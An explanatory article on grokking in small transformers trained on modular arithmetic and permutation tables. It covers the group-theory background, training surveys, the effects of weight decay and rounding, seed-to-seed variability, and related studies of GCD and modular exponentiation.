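# Which mathematical operations transformers learn through grokking, and how the trained networks compute them

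## Operation tables, delayed generalisation and the algebra behind them

Grokking is a pattern in which a neural network fits its training examples early, does no better than guessing on unseen examples for a long time afterwards, and then becomes accurate on those too as training continues. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the pattern in *Grokking* and named it after a verb for deep understanding that the novelist Robert Heinlein coined. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on addition, division and other mathematical operations on sets of about a hundred symbols.

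Such operations suit this purpose for practical reasons. The experiments run quickly on a single graphics processor. The number of possible questions is finite, so, as *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) points out, researchers can check every held-out case instead of estimating from a sample. The algebra behind the answers is also well understood, which helps researchers know what to look for inside a trained network.

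### The task

Addition modulo 5 keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 2. There are five remainders, or residues, and the operation table has 25 entries. Suppose a random draw puts 15 of them in the training set and holds back the other ten:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | ? | ? |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? |
| **2** | 2 | ? | ? | 0 | 1 |
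| **3** | ? | 4 | 0 | ? | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | ? | 2 | ? |

In this example, the network trains on 60% of the table's entries and has to fill in those marked with question marks. Power and colleagues compare this to solving a Sudoku.

A person finds this puzzle trivial because they know what the numerals mean. The network instead receives each element as an arbitrary symbol with no internal structure, as if someone had replaced 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 with K, Q, B, T, M. The entry 3 + 4 = 2 then becomes T∘M = B, where ∘ stands for the unknown operation, and nothing about T shows that it is next to B. The network can learn about an element only from the equations that contain it.

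The blanks can still be filled in if we assume the operation is associative, meaning that moving the brackets doesn't change the result. For example, B∘B is missing, but the training entries include Q∘Q = B, so B∘B = (Q∘Q)∘B. Moving the brackets turns this into Q∘(Q∘B). The table gives Q∘B = T and Q∘T = M, so B∘B = M, or 2 + 2 = 4 in the old names. Addition is associative, but this isn't given in any training entry, and some other operations are not associative.

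A network can also fit the 15 entries by storing them one at a time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a table modulo a prime p has p² entries, each of which a memorising network can handle with its own unrelated parameters, while a single shared operation generates them all. Both solutions fit the training entries perfectly, but only the shared operation also gives the missing ones.

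The tables used in experiments are larger. Addition modulo 97 has 9,409 entries and addition modulo 113 has 12,769. Test accuracy (sometimes called "validation accuracy") is the share of held-out entries that the network gets right. Guessing at random among 97 symbols scores about 1%.

### From symbols to scores

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. This is about the simplest network in which one can follow the whole computation from input to answer. The network takes three symbols in order, a, b and an equals sign, and outputs the answer at the position of the equals sign.

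1. **Embedding.** A matrix W_E stores 128 learned numbers for each symbol. The network looks up these vectors for a, b and "=", and adds to each a second learned vector that encodes its position in the row. At the start of training all these numbers are random, so the vector for 3 is no nearer to the vector for 4 than to any other.
2. **Attention.** So far the three positions have had no contact. Attention heads, of which this network has four, move information between them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that a head makes two separable choices: which positions to read from, and what to copy from them. Each head gives the positions weights that sum to one, takes the weighted mixture of their contents, and adds the result to the vector at the equals sign. That vector now depends on both a and b.
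3. **MLP.** The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a bank of 512 simple units, the neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the 128 numbers at the equals sign and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule with the name ReLU. A further matrix turns the 512 outputs back into 128 numbers and adds them to the vector.
4. **Logits.** The unembedding matrix W_U holds one row of 128 numbers for each possible answer. The dot product of a row with the final vector is that answer's logit, or score. There are 113 logits, and the highest is the network's prediction.

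If x is the vector at the equals sign after attention, steps 3 and 4 amount to one line (leaving out constant terms):

logits = W_U · (x + W_out · ReLU(W_in · x))

The plus sign inside the bracket reflects a general feature of transformers. Elhage and colleagues describe the vector at each position as a running sum, the "residual stream". Every layer adds its output to this sum, and every later layer reads from it. The networks of Power and colleagues had two layers instead of one, a fourth input symbol for the operation, and about 400,000 weights, not counting the embeddings.

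Training starts from random weights. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss measures how little probability falls on the right answers in the training set. Each optimisation step shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Weight decay also shrinks every weight towards zero at each step, regardless of the data, so a weight stays large only if the updates that lower the loss keep restoring it. Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay parameter of 1, so decay removes 0.1% of each weight per step.

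### The first example

Power and colleagues introduced grokking with the example of division modulo 97. Dividing x by y here means finding the residue that gives x when multiplied by y, which is possible for every y except zero. They trained on a random half of the table. Accuracy on that half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half barely rose until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000.

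More surprisingly, the loss on the unseen half rose from about step 100 until about step 100,000, so for most of that time the network was putting less and less probability on the right answers there. Anyone who had stopped training at step 10,000, already a long run by ordinary standards, would have concluded that the network had only memorised its training data.

This run is deliberately extreme. The team switched off weight decay and raised the training limit to a million steps to show how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other experiments used weight decay and a tenth as many steps.

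Later papers measure the delay in different ways. *From Approximation to Emergence* divides the time taken to succeed on the test entries by the time taken to succeed on the training entries, which gives a ratio of about 1,000 or more for the division run. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) subtracts the epoch (one pass through the training set) at which training accuracy reaches 99% from the epoch at which test accuracy reaches 98%, and counts negative results as zero.

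Using that measure, they found that networks can generalise without delay. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the division table, for a range of primes. The smallest networks learned neither half. Somewhat larger ones completed the whole table without delay, including some that by the pair's estimate had ample capacity to memorise the training half. Larger ones again memorised first and generalised later. For the primes 197 and 199, no size in their sample grokked in all ten repetitions. They explain that grokking appears roughly where memorising becomes faster than finding the rule. Power and colleagues had already seen that the two accuracy curves tend to rise together when the training share is larger. A final accuracy of 100% therefore doesn't show whether generalisation was delayed.

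The early papers seem to disagree on whether grokking needs weight decay. The division run grokked without it. Nanda and colleagues, training on 30% of the addition table, report that their networks do not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (pressure that keeps a network simple). The share of the table used for training probably accounts for much of the difference. According to *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), grokking occurs without regularisation at some dataset sizes, but regularisation becomes crucial as the data shrink. Near the size at which it becomes necessary, networks without weight decay sometimes begin to generalise and then stop improving, because rounding errors in the softmax remove the training signal from a large fraction of the examples. The two early experiments also differed in network depth and operation, so comparing them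 does not isolate the effect of the training share.

### Groups, waves and matrices

Whether a half-empty table follows a short rule depends on the algebra of its operation. The most regular tables are those of groups. A group is a set with an operation that satisfies three conditions: the operation is associative, so (a∘b)∘c = a∘(b∘c); an identity element leaves every element unchanged; and every element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The residues modulo 5 form a group under addition, with 0 as the identity and 3 as the inverse of 2, since 2 + 3 = 0. This group is cyclic because repeatedly adding 1 reaches every element.

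A group operation must be associative. Subtraction is not, because (3 − 1) − 1 is 1, while 3 − (1 − 1) is 3. Division is not associative either, so the original example of grokking is not a group operation, although it is closely related to one.

Addition is commutative (a∘b = b∘a), so its table is symmetric about the diagonal. Many groups are not commutative. For example, swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the swaps in the other order gives CAB. The rearrangements, or permutations, of five objects form a non-commutative group called S5. It has 120 elements, so its table has 14,400 entries. Both Power and colleagues and Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on it.

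**Waves.** If we place the residues 0 to 4 around a unit circle, 72 degrees apart, adding 2 is a turn through 144 degrees, and counting past 4 leads back to 0 without any special rule. Residue a has the coordinates cos(2πa/5) and sin(2πa/5), so the cosine takes the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 as a runs from 0 to 4. These values form a wave of frequency 1, which completes one cycle per trip round the circle. At frequency 2, each increase of 1 in a moves the point through 144 degrees, and the cosines are 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81.

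Any list of five numbers, one per residue, is a weighted sum of a constant, these two cosine waves and the two matching sine waves. The same holds for any modulus, given enough frequencies. The waves over the residues in their ordinary order make up the additive Fourier basis. To apply it to a trained embedding, researchers treat each of the 128 coordinates as a list with one number per residue and measure how much of each frequency it contains. If a few frequencies account for most of the total, those are the network's key frequencies.

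**Representations.** Permutations are not arranged around a circle as the numbers modulo n are, so we have to generalise from waves to representations. A representation assigns an invertible square matrix ρ(a) to every element a of a group, so that multiplying the matrices mirrors the group operation: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(a∘b). For addition modulo 5, ρ(a) can be the 2-by-2 matrix that rotates the plane by 72a degrees. Rotating by 144 degrees (for 2) and then by 288 degrees (for 4) gives 432 degrees, which is a full turn plus 72 degrees. This is the rotation for 1, matching 2 + 4 = 1 modulo 5. The entries of these matrices are the cosines and sines from the last two paragraphs, so for a cyclic group a frequency and a representation are nearly the same thing, as Chughtai and colleagues observe.

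A representation is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones. The representation by rotations is irreducible because a turn of 72 degrees moves every line through the origin. Every finite group has a finite set of irreducible representations, and all its other representations are built from them. One of those for S5 is the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers, +1 for a permutation that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for one that takes an odd number. Two odd permutations in a row make an even one, which matches (−1)·(−1) = +1.

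**Characters.** The character of a representation is the trace of its matrix, the sum of the entries on the diagonal. For a rotation by an angle θ it is 2cos θ, which gives 2, 0.62, −1.62, −1.62, 0.62 for the residues modulo 5. In every representation of every finite group, the identity element has the largest character. The combination a∘b∘c⁻¹, where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c, equals the identity exactly when c is the right answer to a∘b. A network that scored each candidate c by the character of a∘b∘c⁻¹ would therefore always give the right answer the highest score, but other candidates could tie with it. For example, the sign representation gives +1 to all 60 even permutations in S5, so it cannot distinguish between them.

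### Multiplication as renamed addition

Multiplication modulo a prime looks like a harder table than addition. If one leaves out zero, it is the same kind of table in disguise. The trick is to write every residue as a power of one fixed element, the generator. Modulo 7 the number 3 will do:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

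The remainders then repeat, because 3⁶ = 729 leaves remainder 1 on division by 7. The exponent that gives a residue is its discrete logarithm, so 2 has logarithm 2 and 4 has logarithm 4. Multiplying two residues adds their logarithms modulo 6. For 2·4, the sum is 2 + 4 = 6, which is 0 modulo 6, so the product is 1, the residue with logarithm 0. Direct multiplication agrees, since 8 is 1 modulo 7. For 5·6, the sum is 5 + 3 = 8, which is 2 modulo 6, so the product is 2, the residue with logarithm 2. Direct multiplication gives 30, which also leaves remainder 2 on division by 7.

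Every prime p has a generator g whose powers run through all p − 1 non-zero residues. If a = g^α and b = g^β, then a·b = g^(α+β), with the exponents added modulo p − 1. Replacing every non-zero residue with its exponent, or discrete logarithm, therefore turns their multiplication table modulo p into the addition table modulo p − 1.

The renaming changes nothing for the network, since its symbols were arbitrary from the start. Power and colleagues conclude that the two operations are indistinguishable to the network, and that the same is true of division modulo p and subtraction modulo p − 1. Their division table fits this almost exactly. Of its 9,312 entries, 9,216 are those of subtraction modulo 96 under other names, and the other 96 have numerator zero, so their answer is always zero.

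The renaming does matter when inspecting the trained network, because an analyst has to list the residues in some order before looking for waves. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) defines a second set of waves, the multiplicative character basis, which runs over the non-zero residues in order of their discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, that order is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and the slowest cosine wave takes the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 along it. In the ordinary order 1 to 6, the values are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1, which looks like jitter.

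The equivalence fails for zero, which is not a power of any other number and so has no logarithm. With a composite modulus, it also fails for some nonzero numbers. Modulo 6, for example, 2·3 = 0, although neither factor is zero. Such factors, called zero-divisors, have no inverses, so a table that contains them cannot be turned into the table of a group by renaming its elements.

### Two questions

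The studies of these networks have two questions to answer: which operation tables do transformers complete, and by what computation?

Test accuracy can show that a transformer has learned an operation, but a failure shows only that it did not learn the operation in the number of steps allowed. Power and colleagues allowed 100,000 steps for most of their experiments. Their division run took longer than that to generalise, so it would have counted as a failure under that limit.

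It is harder to determine how a trained network computes an operation than which operations it learns, because different computations can produce the same table. A network that multiplies modulo 7 without error may be adding discrete logarithms or doing something else. To find out, researchers have to examine the weights, propose an explanation of the computation, and test it by deleting parts of the network. They check whether accuracy falls sharply when they delete the parts they believe are essential, and whether it stays high when they delete everything else.

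## Training surveys: which modular and permutation operations transformers complete

Power and colleagues trained transformers on twelve operations, nine on the residues modulo 97 and three on the permutations in S5. The table lists the nine modular operations, with the answers to 2∘3 and 3∘2 to show how each works and whether the order of the inputs matters.

| Operation (modulo 97) | 2∘3 | 3∘2 |
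|---|---|---|
| x + y | 5 | 5 |
| x − y | 96 | 1 |
| x / y | 33 | 50 |
| x / y if y is odd, otherwise x − y | 33 | 1 |
| x² + y² | 13 | 13 |
| x² + xy + y² | 19 | 19 |
| x² + xy + y² + x | 21 | 22 |
| x³ + xy | 14 | 33 |
| x³ + xy² + y | 29 | 41 |

The operations on S5 are composition x·y, the conjugate x·y·x⁻¹ and the product x·y·x. The paper also discusses multiplication modulo 97 but doesn't list it in the appendix.

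The team used the same two-layer transformer for every operation, with four attention heads and vectors of 128 numbers. They trained it on different shares of each table, with three runs per share and their usual limit of 100,000 steps per run. Each run had its own random seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. For each share, they averaged the best test accuracy from the three runs. An average of 67% can mean that two networks completed the table and the third learned only its training entries.

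### Symmetric operations need less data

The networks generalised on a variety of these operations, but the share of the table they needed for training varied. Power and colleagues found that operations that looked more complicated and less symmetric required a larger share. Addition, multiplication, x² + y² and x² + xy + y² give the same answer when x and y are swapped, and they tended to require less data than closely related operations that don't, such as subtraction, division and x² + xy + y² + x.

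One reason is that if a network treats both orders alike, learning 2 + 3 also teaches it 3 + 2. With a random 30% of the table in training, about 51% of the off-diagonal entries are in the training set or have their mirror image there.

Power and colleagues suspect that symmetric operations are easier to learn partly because of the architecture. A transformer can learn a symmetric operation by ignoring the vectors that encode position, and with them the order of the inputs. Subtraction supports this explanation because it is addition with the second input renamed (3 − 2 equals 3 + 95 modulo 97). If a network had separate embeddings for the first and second inputs, the two operations would be equally hard to learn. These transformers use one embedding for both positions, which gives addition an advantage.

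Subtraction and division, whose tables are almost identical after renaming, needed about the same amount of data.

The most unusual operation the networks learned is the mixed rule, which divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even. (Zero is even, so the rule never divides by zero.) As Power and colleagues point out, x has to act as an element of the additive group for the 49 even values of y and of the multiplicative group for the 48 odd ones. The symbols don't show which values of y are odd, so the network has to learn that from the training entries too. The networks still generalised, so a transformer can complete a table that doesn't come from a single group. We can't tell from test accuracy alone whether such a network carries out two separate computations or a single one that covers both cases.

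### Less data means much longer training

For composition in S5, the team measured generalisation time as the median number of steps to 99% test accuracy across seven seeds, with the limit raised to 500,000 steps. When the training set contained around 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data (144 of the 14,400 entries) raised that median by 40–50%. These increases compound, so going from 30% to 25% multiplies the training time by roughly five to eight.

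The time to fit the training entries stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall as the training set shrank. The delay between fitting and generalising is therefore longest near the smallest training share that still lets the network generalise within the step limit. Power and colleagues saw a similar exponential rise in the time to generalise on every operation for which they could get networks to generalise.

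The share of data an operation appears to need therefore depends partly on how long researchers train the network. At the rate measured for S5, training for five times as many steps makes up for having four or five percentage points less data. Researchers also set very different limits on training. Nanda and colleagues trained for 40,000 epochs on addition, while *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) trained one-layer transformers for up to 300,000 steps on operations modulo 97, with three seeds.

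Some training sets may still be too small for any amount of training to succeed. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) proposes that the critical training set is the smallest one that determines a suitable arrangement of the embeddings. If so, extra steps help only when the training set is large enough to determine that arrangement.

The training method also affects how much data a network needs to generalise. On S5, Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most of the other changes they tried. Random noise in the updates also helped. The learning rate had to stay within a range of about a factor of ten. Poor settings severely limited generalisation, even though every method they compared fitted the training entries.

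The choice of training entries also matters. AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, trained MLPs (networks without attention) on 30% of the table and varied how they sampled it. When some values of a appeared much more often than others, the networks fitted their training data but generalised worse than with an even sample. The embedding of an element that rarely appears in training gets few updates, while weight decay keeps shrinking it.

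### A polynomial that no share of the data rescued

Power and colleagues trained networks on up to 95% of the table for x³ + xy² + y, but none generalised. At 95%, only about 470 of the 9,409 entries are held out, roughly five per row. The networks fitted the training entries perfectly but, as far as the team could tell, learned no pattern from them.

Limited capacity is an unlikely explanation. In another experiment, the team replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with wrong answers from other equations. Every network still reached 100% training accuracy, and up to 1,000 wrong answers did little harm to generalisation. Networks of this size can evidently store many exceptions while learning a rule.

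The failure was observed only within the step limit, with one network design, a separate symbol for every residue, and training settings that the team had tuned on addition and S5. A polynomial that only needed a different learning rate would also have failed. Other operations succeeded under the same conditions, so the polynomial is at least harder for this set-up than they are. Researchers have since proposed a rule for which polynomials such networks can learn.

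### The encoding can decide the outcome

When each residue is an arbitrary symbol, the input doesn't show the size of the numbers. To test the effect of showing it, AlquBoj and colleagues trained MLPs on addition and multiplication modulo 97 with two kinds of input. The MLP that received a and b as plain numbers learned addition without delay but never generalised on multiplication. The MLP with an embedding layer learned both operations after a delay.

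The two tables have almost the same structure, so the difference must come from the encoding. AlquBoj and colleagues attribute the failure to multiplication not being linearly separable. The operations also differ in how often they wrap round. A sum of two residues is always less than twice 97, so reducing it takes at most one subtraction of 97. A product can be as large as 96 · 96 = 9,216, which takes 95 subtractions to reduce. As a increases with b fixed, the answer to a + b rises steadily and drops at most once, while the answer to a·b can rise and drop dozens of times. An embedding discards the order of the numbers, so addition loses this advantage.

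The input encoding can also remove the delay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* replaced the usual input, which has a separate slot for each residue, with a random string of 14 binary digits per residue. The shorter codes made the training entries harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy on modular addition rose together without any regularisation.

These findings suggest a different reading of an earlier negative result for multiplication. In *Machine Learning for Modular Multiplication*, Lauter, Li and colleagues (2024) studied modular multiplication because some cryptographic systems depend on it being hard to undo. They fixed a secret number s and trained a transformer to turn the digits of a into the digits of a·s modulo a prime p, in bases such as 8, 9 and 11. For small primes the network memorised its training examples, but test accuracy was largely 0%. Its wrong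 answers were about as far off as random guesses. The average error in their comparison across primes, secrets and bases was 0.30 to 0.33 of p, and two residues picked at random differ by about a third of p on average.

Lauter and colleagues took this as evidence that modular multiplication is hard for machine learning. But their task is quite different from completing a table, because s is fixed. The network trains on a single row of the multiplication table and can't learn how one row relates to another. If each number had been an arbitrary symbol, the known entries in that row would have given almost no information about the missing ones, so the network could only generalise by using the digits.

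They also stopped training after at most 5,000 epochs, or sooner if the loss on held-out data rose for five epochs in a row. That rule would probably have ended Power and colleagues' division run early, because the run's test loss rose for most of the first 100,000 steps. The result shows what this method achieved on this task, but it gives little evidence about whether transformers can complete multiplication tables.

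### Failures caused by rounding

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* reports that growing logits cause the rounding errors that stop some networks trained without weight decay. Once a network answers every training entry correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its logits, without changing its answers. The softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. When the right answer's logit exceeds every other by about 17, the other exponentials are so small by comparison that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them away in the sum. The computed loss for that entry is then exactly zero, and the right answer's logit receives no further training signal from it.

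Three interventions support this account:

- Computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers postponed the point at which generalisation stopped.
- Replacing the exponential with a function that grows only linearly let MLPs grok addition modulo 113 from 40% of the table without weight decay. With the ordinary softmax they had stayed at chance.
- A modified optimiser removed the part of each update that merely scales the existing weights. With it, a transformer reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 iterations and skipped the memorising phase.

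These experiments suggest that the networks Nanda and colleagues trained without regularisation could have generalised if rounding had not stopped their training. Rounding is less likely to explain the failure on the polynomial, because Power and colleagues used weight decay in their survey.

### How often training succeeds

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can end differently. In a side experiment on S5, Power and colleagues trained networks with different seeds for the same number of steps, which they chose so that about half the networks had reached high test accuracy. A researcher who trained only one of these networks would have had about an even chance of reporting a failure.

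Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, measured how often training succeeded across many random seeds. The study used Glimmer-1-Base, a public language model with 11,856 weights and vectors of 16 numbers. It is useless as a language model but small enough for one person to train hundreds of times. Ootani trained it further on arithmetic written as text, such as "7+5=". The inputs were the digits 0 to 9, and the moduli went up to 10. The addition table has 100 entries, and the tables for operations on three and four digits have 1,000 and 10,000.

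A run counts as a success if its best test accuracy reaches 70%. Ootani calls this grokking, but the criterion doesn't require test accuracy to lag behind training accuracy, and in the addition runs plotted in the paper it never lagged far behind. The success rates therefore measure generalisation, whether delayed or not.

| Operation | Training share | Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
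| a + b, modulo 10 | 80% | weight decay 0 | 20% |
| a + b, modulo 10 | 80% | weight decay 0.01 | 27% |
| a + b, modulo 10 | 80% | weight decay 0.1 | 90% |
| a + b, modulo 10 | 80% | weight decay 1 | 0% |
| a·b + c·d | 20% | modulo 8 | 10 of 10 |
| a·b + c·d | 20% | modulo 10 | 4 of 10 |
| a·b + c·d | 30% | modulo 10 | 10 of 10 |
| (a + b)·(c + d) | 20% | modulo 8 | 10 of 10 |
| (a + b)·(c + d) | 20% | modulo 10 | 3 of 10 |
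| (a + b)·(c + d) | 30% | modulo 10 | 9 of 10 |

**Weight decay.** Changing this one setting moved the success rate on the same addition table between 0% and 90%. A weight decay of 1, which worked for the larger networks of Power and Nanda, ruined every run here, so settings that suit one network can't be assumed to suit another. (The paper gives ten seeds per setting, but ten runs can't produce a rate of 27%. The figure matches the 81 successes in 300 runs of another experiment, described below.)

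**Data share.** A small network learned a·b + c·d modulo 10 almost perfectly when trained on 40% of the table. All ten runs with about 8% of the table failed, which had suggested that the network was too small for the task.

Ootani then split the task between two networks, one for products and one for sums, and gave each 80 examples. At a weight decay of 0.1, the pair succeeded in all ten runs, while a single network with 160 examples of the whole task failed in all ten. Each network in the pair was trained on 80% of its small table, while the single network was trained on 1.6% of the large table for the whole task. A single network that also learned to write out the intermediate products and their sum still failed every time, so the pair's advantage came from this higher coverage rather than from training on the intermediate steps. Some of the pair's successes relied on memorization. In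 one run, the pair was right 97% of the time when its intermediate sum had appeared in training and 10% of the time when it had not.

**Modulus.** Going from modulo 8 to modulo 10 cut the success rate with 20% of the table by 60 to 70 percentage points, while switching between the two formulas changed it by at most 10. Ootani concludes that the data needed depends mainly on the number of possible answers. But the modulus also changes the number of distinct questions. The inputs always run from 0 to 9, so modulo 8 the digits 0 and 8 are interchangeable, as are 1 and 9. The 10,000 entries therefore contain only 8⁴ = 4,096 distinct questions, and a 20% sample covers a larger share of them. Neither explanation accounts for every result. With 30% of the table for a·b + c, all ten runs succeeded modulo 6, but all ten failed modulo 5. Ootani attributes this exception to 5 dividing 10 evenly.

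Rounding differences alone can change whether a training run succeeds. Floating-point addition is not associative: (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. The number of processor threads affects the order in which a computer adds up long sums, so changing it changes only the rounding. Ootani trained models on addition modulo 10 with 300 seeds, once on one thread and once on four, and the outcome changed for 49 of the seeds. Test accuracy fell from 80% to 0% for one seed and rose from 25% to 100% for another. The total number of successes was 74 on one thread and 81 on four, a difference well within chance. Moving from the main processor to a graphics card changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, with 86 successes on one and 85 on the other.

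### What a single run can establish

Three apparent findings from before Ootani's larger comparisons turned out to be wrong. One task had seemed beyond the network's ability, but the result depended on the data share and weight decay. Changing the thread count had seemed to cut the success rate from 95% to 55%, and using a graphics card had seemed to cut it from 95% to 45%, but both effects disappeared when Ootani compared many seeds in pairs.

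Even ten seeds give only a rough estimate of how often training succeeds. Ootani puts the margin of error at 15 to 30 percentage points either way and treats differences of less than about 30 points as noise. Three seeds give a much rougher estimate, because if training succeeds one time in five, all three runs will fail about half the time.

Studies also differ in what the seed controls. In Ootani's study, the seed sets the data split and the order of the examples, and every run starts from the same pretrained weights. In its standard experiments on addition, subtraction and multiplication, *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* uses one data split and varies the model's randomness over ten seeds. Those results could therefore depend on the split, and more model seeds would not reveal this.

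Larger networks may be less erratic. Ootani leaves this open but suggests that rounding effects could average out over more weights. The tiny network may also work differently, since its success had almost no correlation with how far the embeddings concentrated on a few frequencies, over 42 addition runs for each of two moduli. Nanda and colleagues, using a network several times wider, report that grokking on addition occurs consistently, including with other architectures and prime moduli. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduced grokking on addition modulo 97, training on half the table.

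One successful run shows that a network can complete a table, so the successes in the survey by Power and colleagues don't depend on having many seeds. Bad luck is also unlikely to explain the polynomial that failed, since they tried three seeds at every training share and none succeeded. But all those runs used the same step limit, encoding and tuned settings, and more seeds would not show whether one of these caused the failure.

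## Training on other operations: powers, common divisors and families of tasks

A network trained on part of an operation table sees a fixed set of examples, small enough to memorise. Many studies of harder arithmetic instead draw new examples throughout training, so the network rarely sees the same question twice and can't do well on its training questions by memorising them. Its accuracy may still stay flat for a long time and then jump. Researchers often call this grokking too, but the jump shows only that the network was slow to learn something, not that it memorised first.

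### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers is the largest number that divides both. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to find it for pairs of numbers up to a million. The transformers read each number as a string of digits in a chosen base. Each epoch consists of 300,000 pairs, newly drawn from about 10¹² possible ones.

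In base 10, the best network gave the right GCD for 84.7% of random pairs, even though it could produce only 13 of the GCDs from 1 to 100. Its accuracy was high because small GCDs are so common. About 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1, so a network that always answered 1 would be right about 61% of the time.

Charton found that a short rule describes almost all the answers, including the wrong ones. Each trained network has a list of divisors, and it answers with the largest number on the list that divides both inputs. For base 10, the list up to 100 is 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. None of these has a prime factor other than 2 or 5.

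For example, the GCD of 300,015 and 450,030 is 15. Neither 15 nor 3 is on the list. The largest listed number that divides both inputs is 5, so the rule predicts 5. In Charton's tests, the base-10 network output 5 for essentially every pair with a GCD of 15. The base-2 network, whose list contains only powers of 2, output 1.

The lists depend on how numbers are written. The final digits of a decimal number are enough to tell whether 2, 4, 5 or 25 divides it, but divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits.

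With large bases, the networks eventually learned to recognize GCDs divisible by small primes that don't divide the base. One network in base 1000 had learned 13 GCDs by epoch 84, and its training loss then stayed flat for about 100 epochs. Its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 rose from 0.2% at epoch 188 to 93% five epochs later. By epoch 220 it had learned 22 GCDs, because learning 3 also let it recognize 6, 12, 15 and other multiples of 3. Charton compares the process to a sieve, in which each new prime splits every existing class of pairs into those whose GCD is divisible by that prime and those whose GCD isn't.

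Charton says that the classical pattern of grokking can't occur here, because a network that always trains on new pairs has nothing to overfit. The training still resembles grokking in that the network improves suddenly after its training loss has stagnated for a long time.

The choice of training pairs mattered far more than the size of the network. In base 30, networks with fewer than 300,000 weights reached about 93% accuracy, and so did networks with 714 million. When Charton drew the inputs log-uniformly, which makes one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones, the number of GCDs the base-10 network predicted correctly rose from 13 to 48. Also making large GCDs more common raised the best result in any base to 91 correct GCDs.

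The rule no longer held when every GCD was equally common in the training data. The base-10 network still sorted pairs into classes by the divisors it had learned, but the answer it gave for all pairs in a class could change from one epoch to the next. In one such change, accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6%, while the number of GCDs it predicted correctly stayed at 14.

Charton inferred all this from inputs and outputs, without analysing the weights. A rule that predicts the errors is much stronger evidence than an accuracy score, but it doesn't show how the network tests for divisibility. Charton in fact found similar results with recurrent networks, an older design not built from layers of attention heads.

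### Modular exponentiation

Discrete logarithms turn multiplication modulo a prime p into addition, and exponentiation into multiplication. The logarithm of a^b is b times the logarithm of a, modulo p − 1. For example, modulo 7 with generator 3, the logarithm of 2 is 2, so the logarithm of 2⁴ is 2·4 = 8, which is 2 modulo 6. This means 2⁴ equals 2 modulo 7, which is correct because 16 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7. Computing powers modulo 7 is therefore equivalent to multiplying modulo 6, and because 6 is composite, this multiplication has zero divisors.

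Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, adapted Charton's design to this operation. Their four-layer network receives a, b and c and has to output the remainder of a^b on division by c. The numbers a and b go up to a million, and the modulus c runs from 1 to 100. The network reads the numbers in base 1000. The team compared four ways of sampling the training examples, with these test accuracies:

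| Sampling of a and b | Answers as they fall | All answers equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 13.17% | 28.14% |
| Log-uniform | 80.39% | 79.16% |

Africa and colleagues argue that log-uniform sampling helps because uniform sampling produces mostly small answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because making all answers equally common removes this imbalance directly and reached only 28%. Easy examples with small numbers may also help the network learn the hard ones, as Charton suggested for GCDs. Africa and colleagues mention only one random seed, so the difference between 80% and 79% means little. Over 1,000 epochs, networks using the composite bases 999 and 1000 clearly outperformed those using the prime bases 1013 and 1279.

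The evidence of grokking comes from measuring accuracy separately for each modulus. The network learned a few small moduli, such as 2, 4, 10 and 12, within 100 epochs. For most others, accuracy stayed low for a long time and then rose quickly. Between epochs 1725 and 1750, it rose from about 20% to 100% for all the multiples of 23 in the range (23, 46, 69 and 92). Multiples of 31 and 47 also improved together.

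The joint jumps may occur because a number's remainders modulo 2 and modulo 23 together determine its remainder modulo 46. A network that could already handle 2, 3 and 4 would only need to learn 23 to handle all four moduli. No one has shown that the network combines remainders in this way, but the jumps are hard to explain if it learned each modulus separately.

These jumps are not clear cases of delayed generalisation. The team generated new examples throughout training, and the paper doesn't show the network fitting a training set long before each jump. The network could have memorised some examples, because log-uniform sampling often repeats small numbers. Among 10,012 samples with the answer 91, only 512 were distinct, and at one checkpoint the network answered 19 to all of them.

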